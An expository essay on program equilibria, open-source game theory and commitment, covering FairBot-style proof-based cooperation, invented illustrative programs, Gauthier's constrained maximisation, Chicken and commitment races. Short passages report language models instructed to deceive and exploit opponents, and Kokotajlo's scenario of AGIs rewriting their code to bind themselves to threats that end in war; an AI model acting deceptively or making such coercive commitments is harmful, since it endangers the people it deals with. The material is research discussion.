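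A player who had to submit one of these two programs would choose FairBot whatever the other player chose, because she would get 2 instead of 0 against FairBot and 3 instead of 1 against CUPOD. These are the same four payoffs as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here the dominant choice leads both players to cooperate.

### Running the other program

A program could also find out what another program will do by running it. But if both programs do this, they never finish, because each run starts another. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a way to avoid this that Oesterheld had proposed in 2019. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the other program's move.

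If two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright. Each simulation above it copies the move of the one below, so both programs cooperate. With *ε* = 0.1, the chain is nine simulations long on average.

However, DefectBot can exploit the program slightly. DefectBot gets 3 with probability *ε* and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2*ε*, which is 1.2 if *ε* = 0.1. A program that cooperates gets 2, so cooperating is the best reply as long as *ε* is no more than a half. An opponent can't gain by cooperating in the simulation and defecting in the real game, because its code receives the same input in both.

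This approach works even if the other program is too opaque for anyone to prove much about it, such as a large neural network. Oesterheld also shows that his program and the proof-based ones cooperate with each other, though PrudentBot needs a small adjustment. The approach can fail with more than two players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that with three players, each simulation leads to 2 − 2*ε* further simulations on average, so their number can grow without end. Programs with access to the same random numbers can solve this problem by using them to set the same limit on how deep the simulations go.

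### Submitting a program and running it

When Ann submits FairBot, she makes a commitment, because she can't replace the program later and it will make her move without consulting her. But submitting it doesn't determine whether she will cooperate. That depends on a search FairBot runs after receiving Ben's code. If Ann *is* the program, with no separate designer, that search is the decision she makes at the moment.

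The commitment and the live choice are the same code, and a proof about what that code will do is equally valid whether someone wrote the code last year or a second ago. FairBot doesn't require a formal sign of an earlier commitment, though Ben could submit a program that does. Critch notes that each program benefits from its decision to cooperate through a prediction made before that decision, just as in Newcomb's problem.

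A game against FairBot is therefore time-invariant, as long as FairBot can prove that a cooperating program will cooperate. If the program's code is too tangled for FairBot to prove this, FairBot defects and the program gets 0. Deciding earlier wouldn't help the program, though writing clearer code would.

PrudentBot is a less clear case. CooperateBot and FairBot both cooperate with it, but CooperateBot gets 0 and FairBot gets 2. So the game is not strictly decision-determined, because the outcome also depends on what each program would do against DefectBot, which isn't in the game. The outcome in Newcomb's Revenge also depended on a choice the agent never faced. PrudentBot does gain from its check, though, since it gets 3 from CooperateBot instead of 2. It also checks what the other program's cooperation depends on, which has nothing to do with when that program decided.

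### Which program to submit

In the 1980s Binmore suggested modelling players as machines that exchange their code as numbers before they play. Barasz and colleagues note that he still considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. One can defend holding both views by arguing that program games show which program to submit, not that cooperating is rational.

A player who chooses a program knows that the other program will react to it, so she isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the other's move is independent of hers. FairBot is a good program to submit for the same reason that Schelling's buyer was wise to make his bet. A causal decision theorist can agree, because submitting FairBot causes Ben's program to cooperate. The theorist can still hold that someone choosing a move should defect when nothing she does now can affect Ben's move.

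FairBot's code lends some support to this objection, because it doesn't mention payoffs. FairBot would search for the same proof, and cooperate on finding it, even if mutual cooperation were a disaster for both players. So its cooperation hardly shows that an agent who weighs her options will conclude that cooperating is best. Critch and colleagues describe a program that comes a little closer to deliberating, because it cooperates if it can prove that, if it cooperates, the other program will too. Two copies of this program also cooperate with each other, but they don't compare payoffs either.

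Suppose a program used CDT to compare payoffs when it ran. It would treat Ben's move as fixed, calculate that defecting earns 1 more, and defect. Against FairBot it would get 1, the same as DefectBot. A causal decision theorist would not submit this program, even though it chooses by the method she thinks an agent should use at the moment of choice. She was in the same position in Newcomb's problem, where she would have paid in advance to stop herself from taking both boxes.

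The objection therefore shows that program games do not prove the transfer premise. Causal decision theorists can say about programs what they already say about people, that creating an agent who will act irrationally may be beneficial. But program games do show that cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma does not require an earlier promise or someone willing to take the first step on trust. Two FairBots cooperate even though each computes its move after reading the other's code, and neither can be cheated.

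Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. Their programs exchange code with perfect reliability, while human beings can read one another only a little. The programs may also need impossibly long computations.

### The folk theorem

Program equilibria can support a very wide range of outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved this in a result of the kind game theorists call a folk theorem. As Cooper and colleagues restate it, a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players could achieve them by choosing their moves independently, perhaps at random. They are individually rational if each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold her to, which is 1 in this game.

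For example, suppose Ann's and Ben's programs each defect unless the other's code matches its own specified text. If it matches, Ann's program cooperates three quarters of the time, and Ben's always cooperates. When both match, Ann gets 2.25 on average and Ben gets 1.5. Neither can gain by submitting a different program, because the other's program would then defect and whoever switched would get at most 1.

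The theorem's proof relies on matching texts in this way, so these equilibria are as fragile as the copy-matching program. Cooper and colleagues show that programs that simulate each other can reach almost the same range of outcomes more robustly if they share random numbers, but that without shared random numbers they can't reach the whole range.

So Ann has only a weak reason to submit a program just because it forms an equilibrium with another. She also needs some idea of which equilibrium Ben is aiming for. Duclaux and colleagues studied how a population might settle on one. They took eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, CUPOD and bounded FairBot, and worked out how each pair would play, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Some equilibria had full cooperation, others had full defection, and in one both players cooperated with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium,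 each player submitted bounded FairBot with probability at least 1/9.

They then simulated populations in which programs became more common if they earned more than average. With the original eight programs, all populations that started from a random mix ended up cooperating fully, and with a larger set of ten, 97.5% did. Two of the matches among the original eight depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If that problem is resolved the other way, the figure for the eight falls to 95.9%.

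In most of these populations, CooperateBot survived alongside FairBot. The programs that exploit CooperateBot had died out, and the eight programs did not include PrudentBot, which can exploit CooperateBot without losing FairBot's cooperation. The results are encouraging for conditional cooperation, but they depend on which programs the researchers included.

Duclaux and colleagues also considered players who can see only part of each other's code. Suppose each player can always swap her program for one that makes a different move but looks the same to the other player. Then program equilibria in which neither player randomises can produce only the ordinary equilibria of the underlying game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that both defect. Ann's conditional cooperation can function as a contract only if Ben could tell her program from a version that cheats.

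### Experiments with people's programs and language models

In 2013 members of LessWrong held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's source code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing the code was so error-prone that the top finishers ignored it. In that paper, players write their strategies in ordinary prose and a language model interprets them. Other researchers had found that language models with stronger reasoning defect more readily in one-shot games. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* attributes this partly to the models being unable to see the other player's policy, and reports that the same reasoning leads to conditional cooperation when they can read it.

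Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict cooperation from code. They showed models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names and comments removed. That accuracy would be enough for the predictor in Newcomb's problem, but it is much less certain than a proof.

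Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi-K2 write programs for both players. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds. The model could then read the opponent's program and write a new one. Each of the ten runs consisted of ten such matches. The researchers told some players only to maximise their payoffs, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive and purely payoff-maximising players exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. But when the researchers used the results to simulate an evolving population, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix.

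The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match. After that, the model mostly wrote simpler programs that responded to the opponent's earlier moves, much like tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from the threat of retaliation in later rounds, which doesn't exist when the Prisoner's Dilemma is played only once.

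## How a player who separates committed from free cooperation loses it

FairBot's move doesn't depend on when the other program decided its move. But Ben might think Ann's cooperation counts only if she fixed it in advance, or Ann might think she owes cooperation only where she has committed to it. Three small programs, LockBot, SplitBot and CausalBot, show what happens to players who make this distinction. All three are invented for illustration, although LockBot closely resembles a published program. The payoffs are the same as before.

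### A counterparty that accepts only fixed cooperation

Suppose Ben thinks that a player who will look at his program before choosing her move is still free to defect, so he submits a program called LockBot. LockBot runs Ann's program until it returns a move, asks to read Ben's code, or exceeds a time limit. If Ann's program returns "cooperate", LockBot cooperates. Otherwise, LockBot defects.

Ann submits FairBot, which immediately asks to read the code of Ben's program, LockBot, so LockBot defects. FairBot therefore finds no proof that LockBot will cooperate and defects as well, and they get 1 each. If Ben had submitted FairBot, they would have had 2 each. Ann's program defected only because LockBot did, but Ben may take the result as confirming his fear that a player who keeps her move open will defect.

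Two LockBots do no better. Each runs the other, which requests its opponent's code, so both defect. LockBot has to examine the other program to find out whether its cooperation is fixed, but doing so makes it fail the same test when another LockBot runs it.

CooperateBot passes the test and gets 2 from LockBot, the most any program can get from it. But the pair is not a program equilibrium, because Ben could get 3 from CooperateBot by switching to PrudentBot. LockBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which would have cooperated anyway, and defects against the program whose cooperation depended on Ben's. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with the other program.

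OBot, one of the eight programs whose matches Duclaux and colleagues worked out, is a published program similar to this player. It runs the other program against CooperateBot and then against DefectBot, and cooperates only if the other program cooperates with both. FairBot defects against DefectBot, so OBot and FairBot defect against each other, as do two OBots. OBot is in none of the fully cooperative equilibria they found, but it is in the equilibrium where both players cooperate with probability 11/18. In that equilibrium, each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time, and a program that exploits CooperateBot the rest of the time. Their average payoff is 1.5, compared with 2 in the fully cooperative equilibria.

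Critch and colleagues describe FairBot as rewarding both legible cooperation and programs that reward it. LockBot rewards only locked cooperation. FairBot's cooperation is fully legible but not locked, so LockBot does not reward it, and FairBot therefore does not reward LockBot.

### An agent that cooperates only if it committed

The distinction also hurts Ann when she applies it to herself. Suppose she believes in keeping commitments, but thinks that without one she should do whatever benefits her most at the time. SplitBot follows this policy by checking a record of its commitments. If one covers this game, it plays as FairBot would. If the record is empty, it defects.

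Ben submits FairBot, which can read both SplitBot's code and its record. If SplitBot could not commit beforehand, its second branch will run. FairBot finds no proof that SplitBot will cooperate, so it defects, and both get 1. If SplitBot can commit before FairBot reads it, and committing lowers its payoff by *c*, it gets 2 − *c* by committing, so it should commit whenever *c* is below 1. If Ann had submitted FairBot instead, she would have got 2 in either case.

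If the chance to commit comes up with probability *q* and committing reduces the payoff by *c*, SplitBot averages 1 + *q*(1 − *c*). With *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2, that is 1.4. Ann loses 0.6 by submitting SplitBot instead of FairBot, and only 0.1 of that comes from the reduced payoff when she commits. She loses the other 0.5 in games where the chance didn't come up, even though cooperation was no harder in those games for a program without the split.

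The second branch is an instruction to defect, and Ben's program can read it as one, though Ann might describe it as keeping her options open. She could replace it with a routine that evaluates the situation when the time comes. Ben's program would then read that routine and cooperate only if it could prove that the routine ends in cooperation.

### A causal reasoner against FairBot

Few people would knowingly write SplitBot's second branch. However, a program that follows CDT at every step ends up with the same behaviour.

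CausalBot is such a program. Whatever probability it assigns to FairBot cooperating, it expects to get 1 more by defecting, so no information about FairBot will change its move. It would defect even if it knew that FairBot's move would match its own, because its move doesn't cause FairBot's, and it would correctly expect to get 1.

If the same reasoner can choose which program to submit, it submits FairBot, and it would give up as much as 1 in payoff for the chance to choose. It cooperates when it can arrange to in advance and defects when it can't, although nobody gave it separate rules for the two cases. It asks what its choice will cause both times and gets different answers.

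Two CausalBots also get 1 each, like any pair of CDT agents who know they are twins. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), most of the literature on Newcomb's problem is about whether to cooperate with an exact copy.

Being able to choose the program doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* reports that learners who repeatedly switched to the best response to each other failed to settle on cooperative equilibria, both in its own experiments and in earlier work on program games. A designer can submit a program like FairBot only if she knows about such programs or comes across one.

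The table gives the payoff to the program on the left.

| | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | LockBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LockBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **SplitBot, no commitment** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **SplitBot, committed at cost *c*** | 2 − *c* | 2 − *c* | 2 − *c* | 1 − *c* |
| **CausalBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

CausalBot and an uncommitted SplitBot both do well against CooperateBot, but PrudentBot does just as well without losing FairBot's cooperation. Even a committed SplitBot gets nothing from LockBot, because SplitBot's commitment is conditional and it still has to read Ben's code.

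### Commitment as evidence and commitment as a condition

Ben could have a good reason for caring whether Ann has committed. Suppose he moves first and thinks she will return his cooperation with probability *r*, and will defect if he defects. Cooperating is worth 2*r* to him and defecting is worth 1, so he should cooperate if *r* is above one half. A signed contract might raise *r* from 0.4 to 0.95, in which case he should cooperate instead of defecting.

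Evidence other than the contract could raise *r* by the same amount. Ben might learn that Ann has returned cooperation nineteen times out of twenty when nothing bound her to, or he might read her decision procedure. If he cares about the contract because it is evidence of what she will do, he will cooperate in any of these cases. Neither of them loses anything when he uses commitment this way, as long as he counts other evidence too.

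Ben might instead refuse to cooperate without a contract, whatever else he knows. Suppose Ann has no contract, but he is 99% sure that she will return his cooperation. He still defects and gets 1, although cooperating had an expected payoff of 1.98.

We can tell these attitudes apart by imagining that Ben learns for certain how Ann will respond to each of his moves before he learns whether she signed a contract. If learning about the contract changes his move, he was not using it as evidence of how she would respond, since he already knew that. In that case Ann's problem is no longer decision-determined, and like an agent who faces the Alphabetical Box, she may be right to give something up to use a different procedure.

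Barasz and colleagues make this contrast exact for programs by proving that a "modal agent" always treats behaviourally equivalent programs alike, however different their code. A modal agent, such as FairBot or PrudentBot, acts only on what it can prove about the other program's moves, either against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if Peano arithmetic proves that they make the same move against every opponent.

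OBot requires only a certain behaviour, unconditional cooperation, while LockBot also requires the cooperation to have come about in a certain way. For example, a program could read Ben's code, discard it and cooperate. This program makes the same move as CooperateBot against every opponent, but LockBot defects against it because it requested the code. OBot would cooperate with both programs, since it checks only what a program does against its two test opponents.

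Evidence can mislead Ben if it concerns a move other than the one Ann will make toward him. JustBot, another program from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program can exploit this by recognising FairBot's exact text, cooperating with it, and defecting against everyone else. JustBot then cooperates and gets 0. Ann's contract to repay Carol can mislead Ben in the same way, because it shows only that she is willing to sign contracts.

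The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive. Critch and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that cooperates with probability *q* if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with probability at least *q*. When two of these programs meet, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, if *q* is at least one half and they can search through long enough proofs. With *q* = 0.95, both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

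Critch and colleagues also suggest how institutions might cooperate on evidence alone. In their example, two organisations have each adopted policies that will make them cooperate once they know the other will. Representatives of each inspect the other's policies, culture and staff, and attach their findings to a signed statement predicting that both will cooperate. Each organisation reads the statement and the findings, concludes that the other will cooperate, and does so itself. They call this a "cooperative affidavit" and point out that it isn't a contract, because it adds no way of enforcing anything.

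The affidavit's argument is circular because it predicts cooperation partly on the grounds that people will believe the prediction. The proof that two FairBots cooperate is circular in a similar way, and it is valid. Critch and colleagues conjecture that an argument of exactly the affidavit's form can prove Löb's theorem, but the question remains open. If one of the organisations insisted on an enforceable contract, the statement would be false when its representatives signed it, and the other organisation would be right not to cooperate.

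### Cooperators built on different principles

If programs respond only to what others will do, they should be able to cooperate even when their designers took different approaches. Oesterheld checked this in 2022 for four programs: FairBot, PrudentBot, Critch and colleagues' CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"), and his own simulating program, which has a small probability *ε* of cooperating outright. He found that every pairing of the four leads to mutual cooperation and is a program equilibrium, if *ε* is small enough and PrudentBot's test isn't too strict.

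The simulating program cooperates easily with programs like FairBot because playing against it is like playing against a copy of oneself. It either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates if FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates. Such a proof would therefore make the simulating program cooperate, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists. FairBot finds it, and both cooperate.

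CIMCIC searches for a proof that if it cooperates, the other program will too. In this match, that follows directly from the simulating program's code, without Löb's theorem. CIMCIC's match with FairBot requires the theorem. As Critch and colleagues showed, a short proof that both cooperate can be extended by a few lines into the proof that each program searches for.

The simulating program cooperates with DefectBot with probability *ε*, so Oesterheld has PrudentBot require only a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot with probability at least *θ*. This works if *θ* is no greater than 1 − *ε*. With *ε* = 0.1 and *θ* = 0.9, both programs cooperate and get 2. If *θ* is slightly too high, at 0.95, PrudentBot defects. The simulating program then cooperates a tenth of the time, so PrudentBot averages 1.2, which is 0.8 less than it gets when both cooperate, and the simulating program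 averages 0.9.

These results mostly leave out limits on proof length. They do show that the programs have more in common than the details of their code, since one of them needs no logic. The copy-matching program cooperates with none of the four.

FairBots can also cooperate when they use different axioms. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other assumes that it is inconsistent. They cooperate because each can prove everything that Peano arithmetic can, and Peano arithmetic can prove this about them.

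Programs that sound cooperative are not always compatible with each other, as FairBot's match with CUPOD showed. Barasz and colleagues also describe a series of "waiting" FairBots, whose cooperation can be proved only from increasingly strong axioms. They report, without including the proof, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with the waiting FairBots far enough along in the series. Cooperation fails here because of what the programs can prove, not because of when either of them settled its move.

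A variety of designs can protect cooperation from a program that defects against one of them. In their larger library of ten programs, Duclaux and colleagues included one that defects against FairBot's exact text and cooperates with every other program, including DefectBot. This helps DefectBot survive at FairBot's expense, and a few of the simulated populations spent long periods near full defection. The researchers then added CIMCIC and its mirror image. CIMCIC makes the same moves as FairBot against all eight original programs, but its text is different, so the program that defects against FairBot cooperates with it. Every simulated population then reached full cooperation, with both CIMCIC and FairBot surviving.

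### The case for demanding a lock

LockBot's one advantage is that it never has to prove anything about what another program will do later. It can tell whether Ann has locked in her cooperation by running her program up to the first request for input. Checking a future choice may take far more work, and may be impossible with a fixed limit on the length of proofs.

Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program called AntiBot. Playing against itself, AntiBot looks for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If there were such a proof, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false. Sound axioms can't prove anything false, so no such proof exists. AntiBot therefore defects, although this can't be proved in *k* symbols or fewer.

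Cooperation can be hard to prove for a similar reason. Another of their programs searches for a proof that its opponent is exactly CUPOD, and cooperates if the search fails. It cooperates with FairBot, but to prove this, FairBot has to prove that the search fails, which raises the same unsolved problem as a bounded PrudentBot. If no such proof fits within the limit, FairBot defects and the other program gets 0, whereas CooperateBot would have got 2 in its place. A program in this position would do better to commit to cooperating in advance than to make its cooperation depend on a search that FairBot can't prove will fail.

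The best argument for insisting on a lock, however, is that it shifts the burden of checking to the other player. Suppose Ben is going to play a hundred strangers. He can't trust them without checking, because if they knew he didn't check, they would submit programs that cheat him. Checking a lock doesn't reduce his payoff, but reading a program thoroughly reduces it by 0.5. Ninety of the strangers can each give up 0.1 for a lock that holds them to returning his cooperation, and the other ten can't get one.

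If Ben cooperates only with players who have a lock, the ninety buy one. He gets 2 from each of them and 1 from each of the rest, an average of 1.9. If he is also willing to read the programs of players without a lock, nobody has any reason to buy one. He then reads all hundred programs and averages only 1.5, even if every player cooperates. He does better with the strict rule, although he turns away ten players who would have cooperated. More generally, if reading a program lowers his payoff by *s* and a fraction *f* of the players can get locks, Ben averages 1 + *f* with the strict rule and 2 − *s* with the lenient one, so the strict rule is better when *f* is greater than 1 − *s*. If *s* is greater than 1, Ben should never read a program, and he loses nothing by being strict.

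This is a good argument, but it requires Ben to turn away players without locks when doing so is against his interest at the time. If such a player turns up, he would get 1.5 by reading her program and only 1 by turning her away. If the strangers expect him to give in, they won't buy locks, so the rule works only if they can tell that he will refuse. Unless he binds himself to refuse, he is asking them to rely on a choice he hasn't made yet, though he won't rely on such choices from them.

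The argument also doesn't justify LockBot as it stands. The ninety strangers bought conditional locks, like the referee who copies Ben's move, and a referee has to look at Ben's move to copy it. LockBot defects against anything that looks at the other player's move, and accepts only unconditional cooperation. A player who locks herself into cooperating unconditionally has to hope that Ben won't take the 3 she has made available to him.

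The argument supports using anything Ben can check easily, not just a lock. Finding a proof may take a very long search, but checking one is much easier. Critch and colleagues assume that checking takes time proportional to the proof's length. Ann could therefore find a proof that her program will cooperate and send it to Ben with the code. He would save most of the 0.5, and the ten players who can't get locks could send proofs too.

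Requiring a binding commitment makes sense if it is hard to tell how other players will decide, most of them can easily make a conditional commitment, and they have no other easy way to show what they will do. The last condition usually holds for a stranger who has only her word to offer, but not for programs whose designers can supply short proofs of what they will do.

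## When a visible advance commitment matters

Most people can't send each other proofs, so they have to judge one another by manner and reputation, sometimes wrongly. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier asks whether people still benefit from being disposed to cooperate under these conditions. He calls someone who does whatever is best for her at the time a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she takes to be like herself, even when she could gain by defecting. With everyone else, she acts like a straightforward maximiser.

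The comparison is easy if everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993) quotes Gauthier's argument for this case. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, nobody cooperates with a straightforward maximiser, so she always gets 1. A constrained maximiser gets 2 with other constrained maximisers and 1 with everyone else. If constrained maximisers make up a share *r* of the population, she averages 1 + *r*.

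### When people misjudge each other

Now suppose people make mistakes. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for another constrained maximiser with probability *q*, in which case she cooperates and he defects. The table gives the average payoff to the person on the left.

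| | Meets a constrained maximiser | Meets a straightforward maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximiser** | 1 + *p* | 1 − *q* |
| **Straightforward maximiser** | 1 + 2*q* | 1 |

A constrained maximiser meets her own kind with probability *r*, so she averages 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* overall. A straightforward maximiser averages 1 + 2*rq*. The constrained maximiser does better when *rp* is greater than (1 + *r*)*q*, which is the same as

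*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as they are fooled by a straightforward maximiser. This ratio must be above eleven if they are only a tenth of the population, and above two even if almost everyone is a constrained maximiser.

Gauthier's own formula covers any Prisoner's Dilemma. He sets the payoff for exploiting someone at 1 and the victim's payoff at 0, and writes *u*″ for mutual cooperation and *u*′ for mutual defection. His condition is

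*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)].

Dividing the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 by 3 puts them on his scale, with *u*″ = 2/3 and *u*′ = 1/3. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1/*r* − 1, so their sum is 1 + 1/*r*, as before.

Whether constrained maximisers do better than straightforward maximisers therefore depends on the population they are in. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, they do better only if they are more than a third of the population. If they are a quarter, they average 1.05 and straightforward maximisers 1.10. If they are half, they average 1.30 and straightforward maximisers 1.20. Mintoff describes a related objection, that Gauthier has each person choose a disposition as though everyone else's were fixed, although the others are choosing too. Someone who expects few others to choose constraint has reason not to choose it herself.

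Suppose two people can each sign a contract to cooperate if the other signs, and both can check the signatures. Two constrained maximisers would average 1 + *p* without the contract and get 2 with it, so it is worth 1 − *p* to each of them. They were already willing to cooperate, so the contract only removes the risk of misjudging each other. But a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one gains 1 + *q* from the contract, because it also changes what the straightforward maximiser will do.

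Mintoff points out a problem that isn't visible in the probability *p*. Two constrained maximisers may not cooperate even if they know each other's dispositions perfectly. Each will cooperate if and only if she expects the other to, so each may wait for a reason to expect it. Two FairBots face the same problem, and Löb's theorem implies that they will cooperate, but this relies on their searching for proofs, which isn't how people decide.

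A constrained maximiser could instead cooperate with other constrained maximisers. Mintoff finds this circular, because nobody could tell who counts as one without already understanding the term. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested identifying constrained maximisers by a separate trait, such as being ready to return cooperation when they move second. Ann could have shown Ben this trait in their first game, where he moved first. Campbell's approach, like PrudentBot's test against DefectBot, uses conduct in one game to predict conduct in another.

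### When a commitment is hard to see

People can misread commitments as well as dispositions. Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that the first player loses the advantage of moving first if the second player observes that move with even slight noise.

The game between Row and Column shows why. Column wanted to commit to left so that Row would play top. Suppose she leaves her move with a referee, whose report to Row is wrong 1% of the time. If Row is sure she chose left, he will treat a report of "right" as an error and play top anyway. Column can then choose right and get 4 instead of 3. Row can foresee this, so he can't be sure she chose left.

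This argument assumes that the players don't randomise. If they can, there is an equilibrium in which Column chooses left 99% of the time. Row always plays top when the report is "left" and plays it about 49% of the time when the report is "right". Column averages about 2.99, almost 3. So a little noise need not make a commitment worthless, but Row has to move away from top after a "right" report often enough that Column doesn't gain by switching to right.

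### Chicken

Two constrained maximisers both gain when they read each other correctly, but in the game of Chicken, a player who gains from a visible commitment does so at the other's expense. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Ann goes straight** | 3, 1 | −8, −8 |

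Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. In two of the game's equilibria, one driver goes straight and gets 3 while the other swerves and gets 1. In the third, each goes straight with probability 0.1, so they average 1.9 each and crash 1% of the time.

Ann can do better by committing first. If Ben sees her throw her steering wheel out of the window, he can get 1 by swerving or −8 by going straight, so he swerves and she gets 3. But if he throws his own wheel out at the same moment, they both get −8.

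She doesn't need to throw away the wheel if Ben can read how she decides. If he sees that she will go straight whatever he does, he has the same reason to swerve, no matter when she makes that decision. The outcome depends on which driver adjusts to the other. Against FairBot, a player could safely make her cooperation depend on what the other program would do, but in Chicken, a driver who will swerve if Ben goes straight gives him a reason to go straight.

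### Whether an outcome survives a first move

In *A note on robustness of equilibria with respect to commitment opportunities*, Rosenthal (1991) proposed a test for situations like this. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993) explain in *Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing* that, under this test, an equilibrium is commitment-robust if neither player could get more by moving first and letting the other see the move.

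No equilibrium in Chicken passes the test. The driver who swerves and gets 1 would rather move first and get 3, and in the equilibrium where both drivers average 1.9, either would too. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma passes, because moving first helps a player there only if she can make her move depend on the other player's, as Ann did with her referee.

The test can also pick out a good outcome. Van Damme and Hurkens describe a game in which each player gets 2 if both choose one option, 1 if both choose the other, and nothing if their choices differ. Matching on either option is an equilibrium, but only the better equilibrium is commitment-robust, because either player could avoid the worse one by moving first.

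Van Damme and Hurkens doubt that failing the test rules an equilibrium out. Rosenthal imagines one player moving first, but if both have that opportunity, each may hold back, fearing that the other will commit at the same moment. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore study a two-period game in which each player chooses when to move, and a player who waits sees what the other has already done. Every equilibrium without randomisation can survive in this game, including both lopsided ones in Chicken. Equilibria with randomisation survive only if neither player would gain by moving first, so the one in which the drivers average 1.9 disappears.

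We can work out what replaces it if neither driver has reason to expect the other to give way. Suppose each commits to going straight in the first period with probability *x* and otherwise waits. If both wait, they play as they did before and average 1.9. Committing is worth 3 − 11*x*, because the other driver swerves unless he has committed too. Waiting is worth *x* + 1.9(1 − *x*). Committing is worth the same as waiting when *x* is about 0.109, and each driver then averages about 1.80.

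Deciding whether to commit has become another game of Chicken. The opportunity to commit has made both drivers worse off and doubled the chance of a crash, to about 2%. Adding more periods in which they can commit lowers their average payoff further, towards the 1 that either could have had by giving way.

A partial ability to commit can also hurt a player who isn't racing a rival to commit first. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) study a leader who can commit only to certain sets of actions. For some collections of these sets, she can end up with a lower payoff than in her worst equilibrium of the game where both players move at once.

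Commitment works better where the players' interests agree. In Dutta and Ishii (2013), *Coordinating by Not Committing*, players can rule out some of their own actions over several periods, giving up a little payoff each time, or give up the ability to commit. In pure coordination games, where the players want to match each other's choices, their model leads only to the outcome that is best for both, and the players can reach it without committing to anything. Ann could have forced the good outcome at little loss, so if she leaves her options open, Ben can infer that she already expects it. Dutta and Ishii don't claim that this works in every game, and in Chicken the drivers disagree about which outcome to force.

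### Commitment races

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* generalises from Chicken to any agents who choose entirely by expected consequences. Such agents ignore how their options came about. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation is at stake. Each therefore wants to commit before the others. But the sooner an agent commits, the less it knows about the others and the less time it has had to think.

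Kokotajlo says that "first" and "later" are just helpful metaphors here. Each agent learns about the others in its own order and responds to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent that someone else predicted last year can therefore be "first" even if it decides tomorrow.

He worries mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, because an AGI might be able to commit itself by altering its own code. In his example, two AGIs each resolve to punish bullies, but they define bullying by different standards of fair division. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into war.

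Two reasonable standards can clash, as when Ann and Ben divide a pie of twelve slices. Ann could enjoy all twelve, but Ben has no use for more than six. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them six slices each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could have enjoyed, so Ann gets eight of her possible twelve and Ben gets four of his possible six. If Ann has bound herself to the second standard and Ben to the first, and both are bound to fight rather than accept less, they will fight because they demand fourteen slices between them.

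One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would all gain by thinking longer, but each has a reason to stop early. He is not certain that the problem is big, and he offers the argument as a reason to think harder about it.

Programs that read each other's code can face a similar race to commit first. Suppose Ann can rewrite her program and prove to Ben what it says, and he can't deny having seen the proof. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she could submit a program that cooperates 60% of the time if Ben's program is sure to cooperate, and always defects if it isn't. Ben gets 1.2 on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If he chooses his best response, he cooperates and Ann gets 2.4 on average. If Ben had proved a similar program first, Ann's best response would have given her only 1.2.

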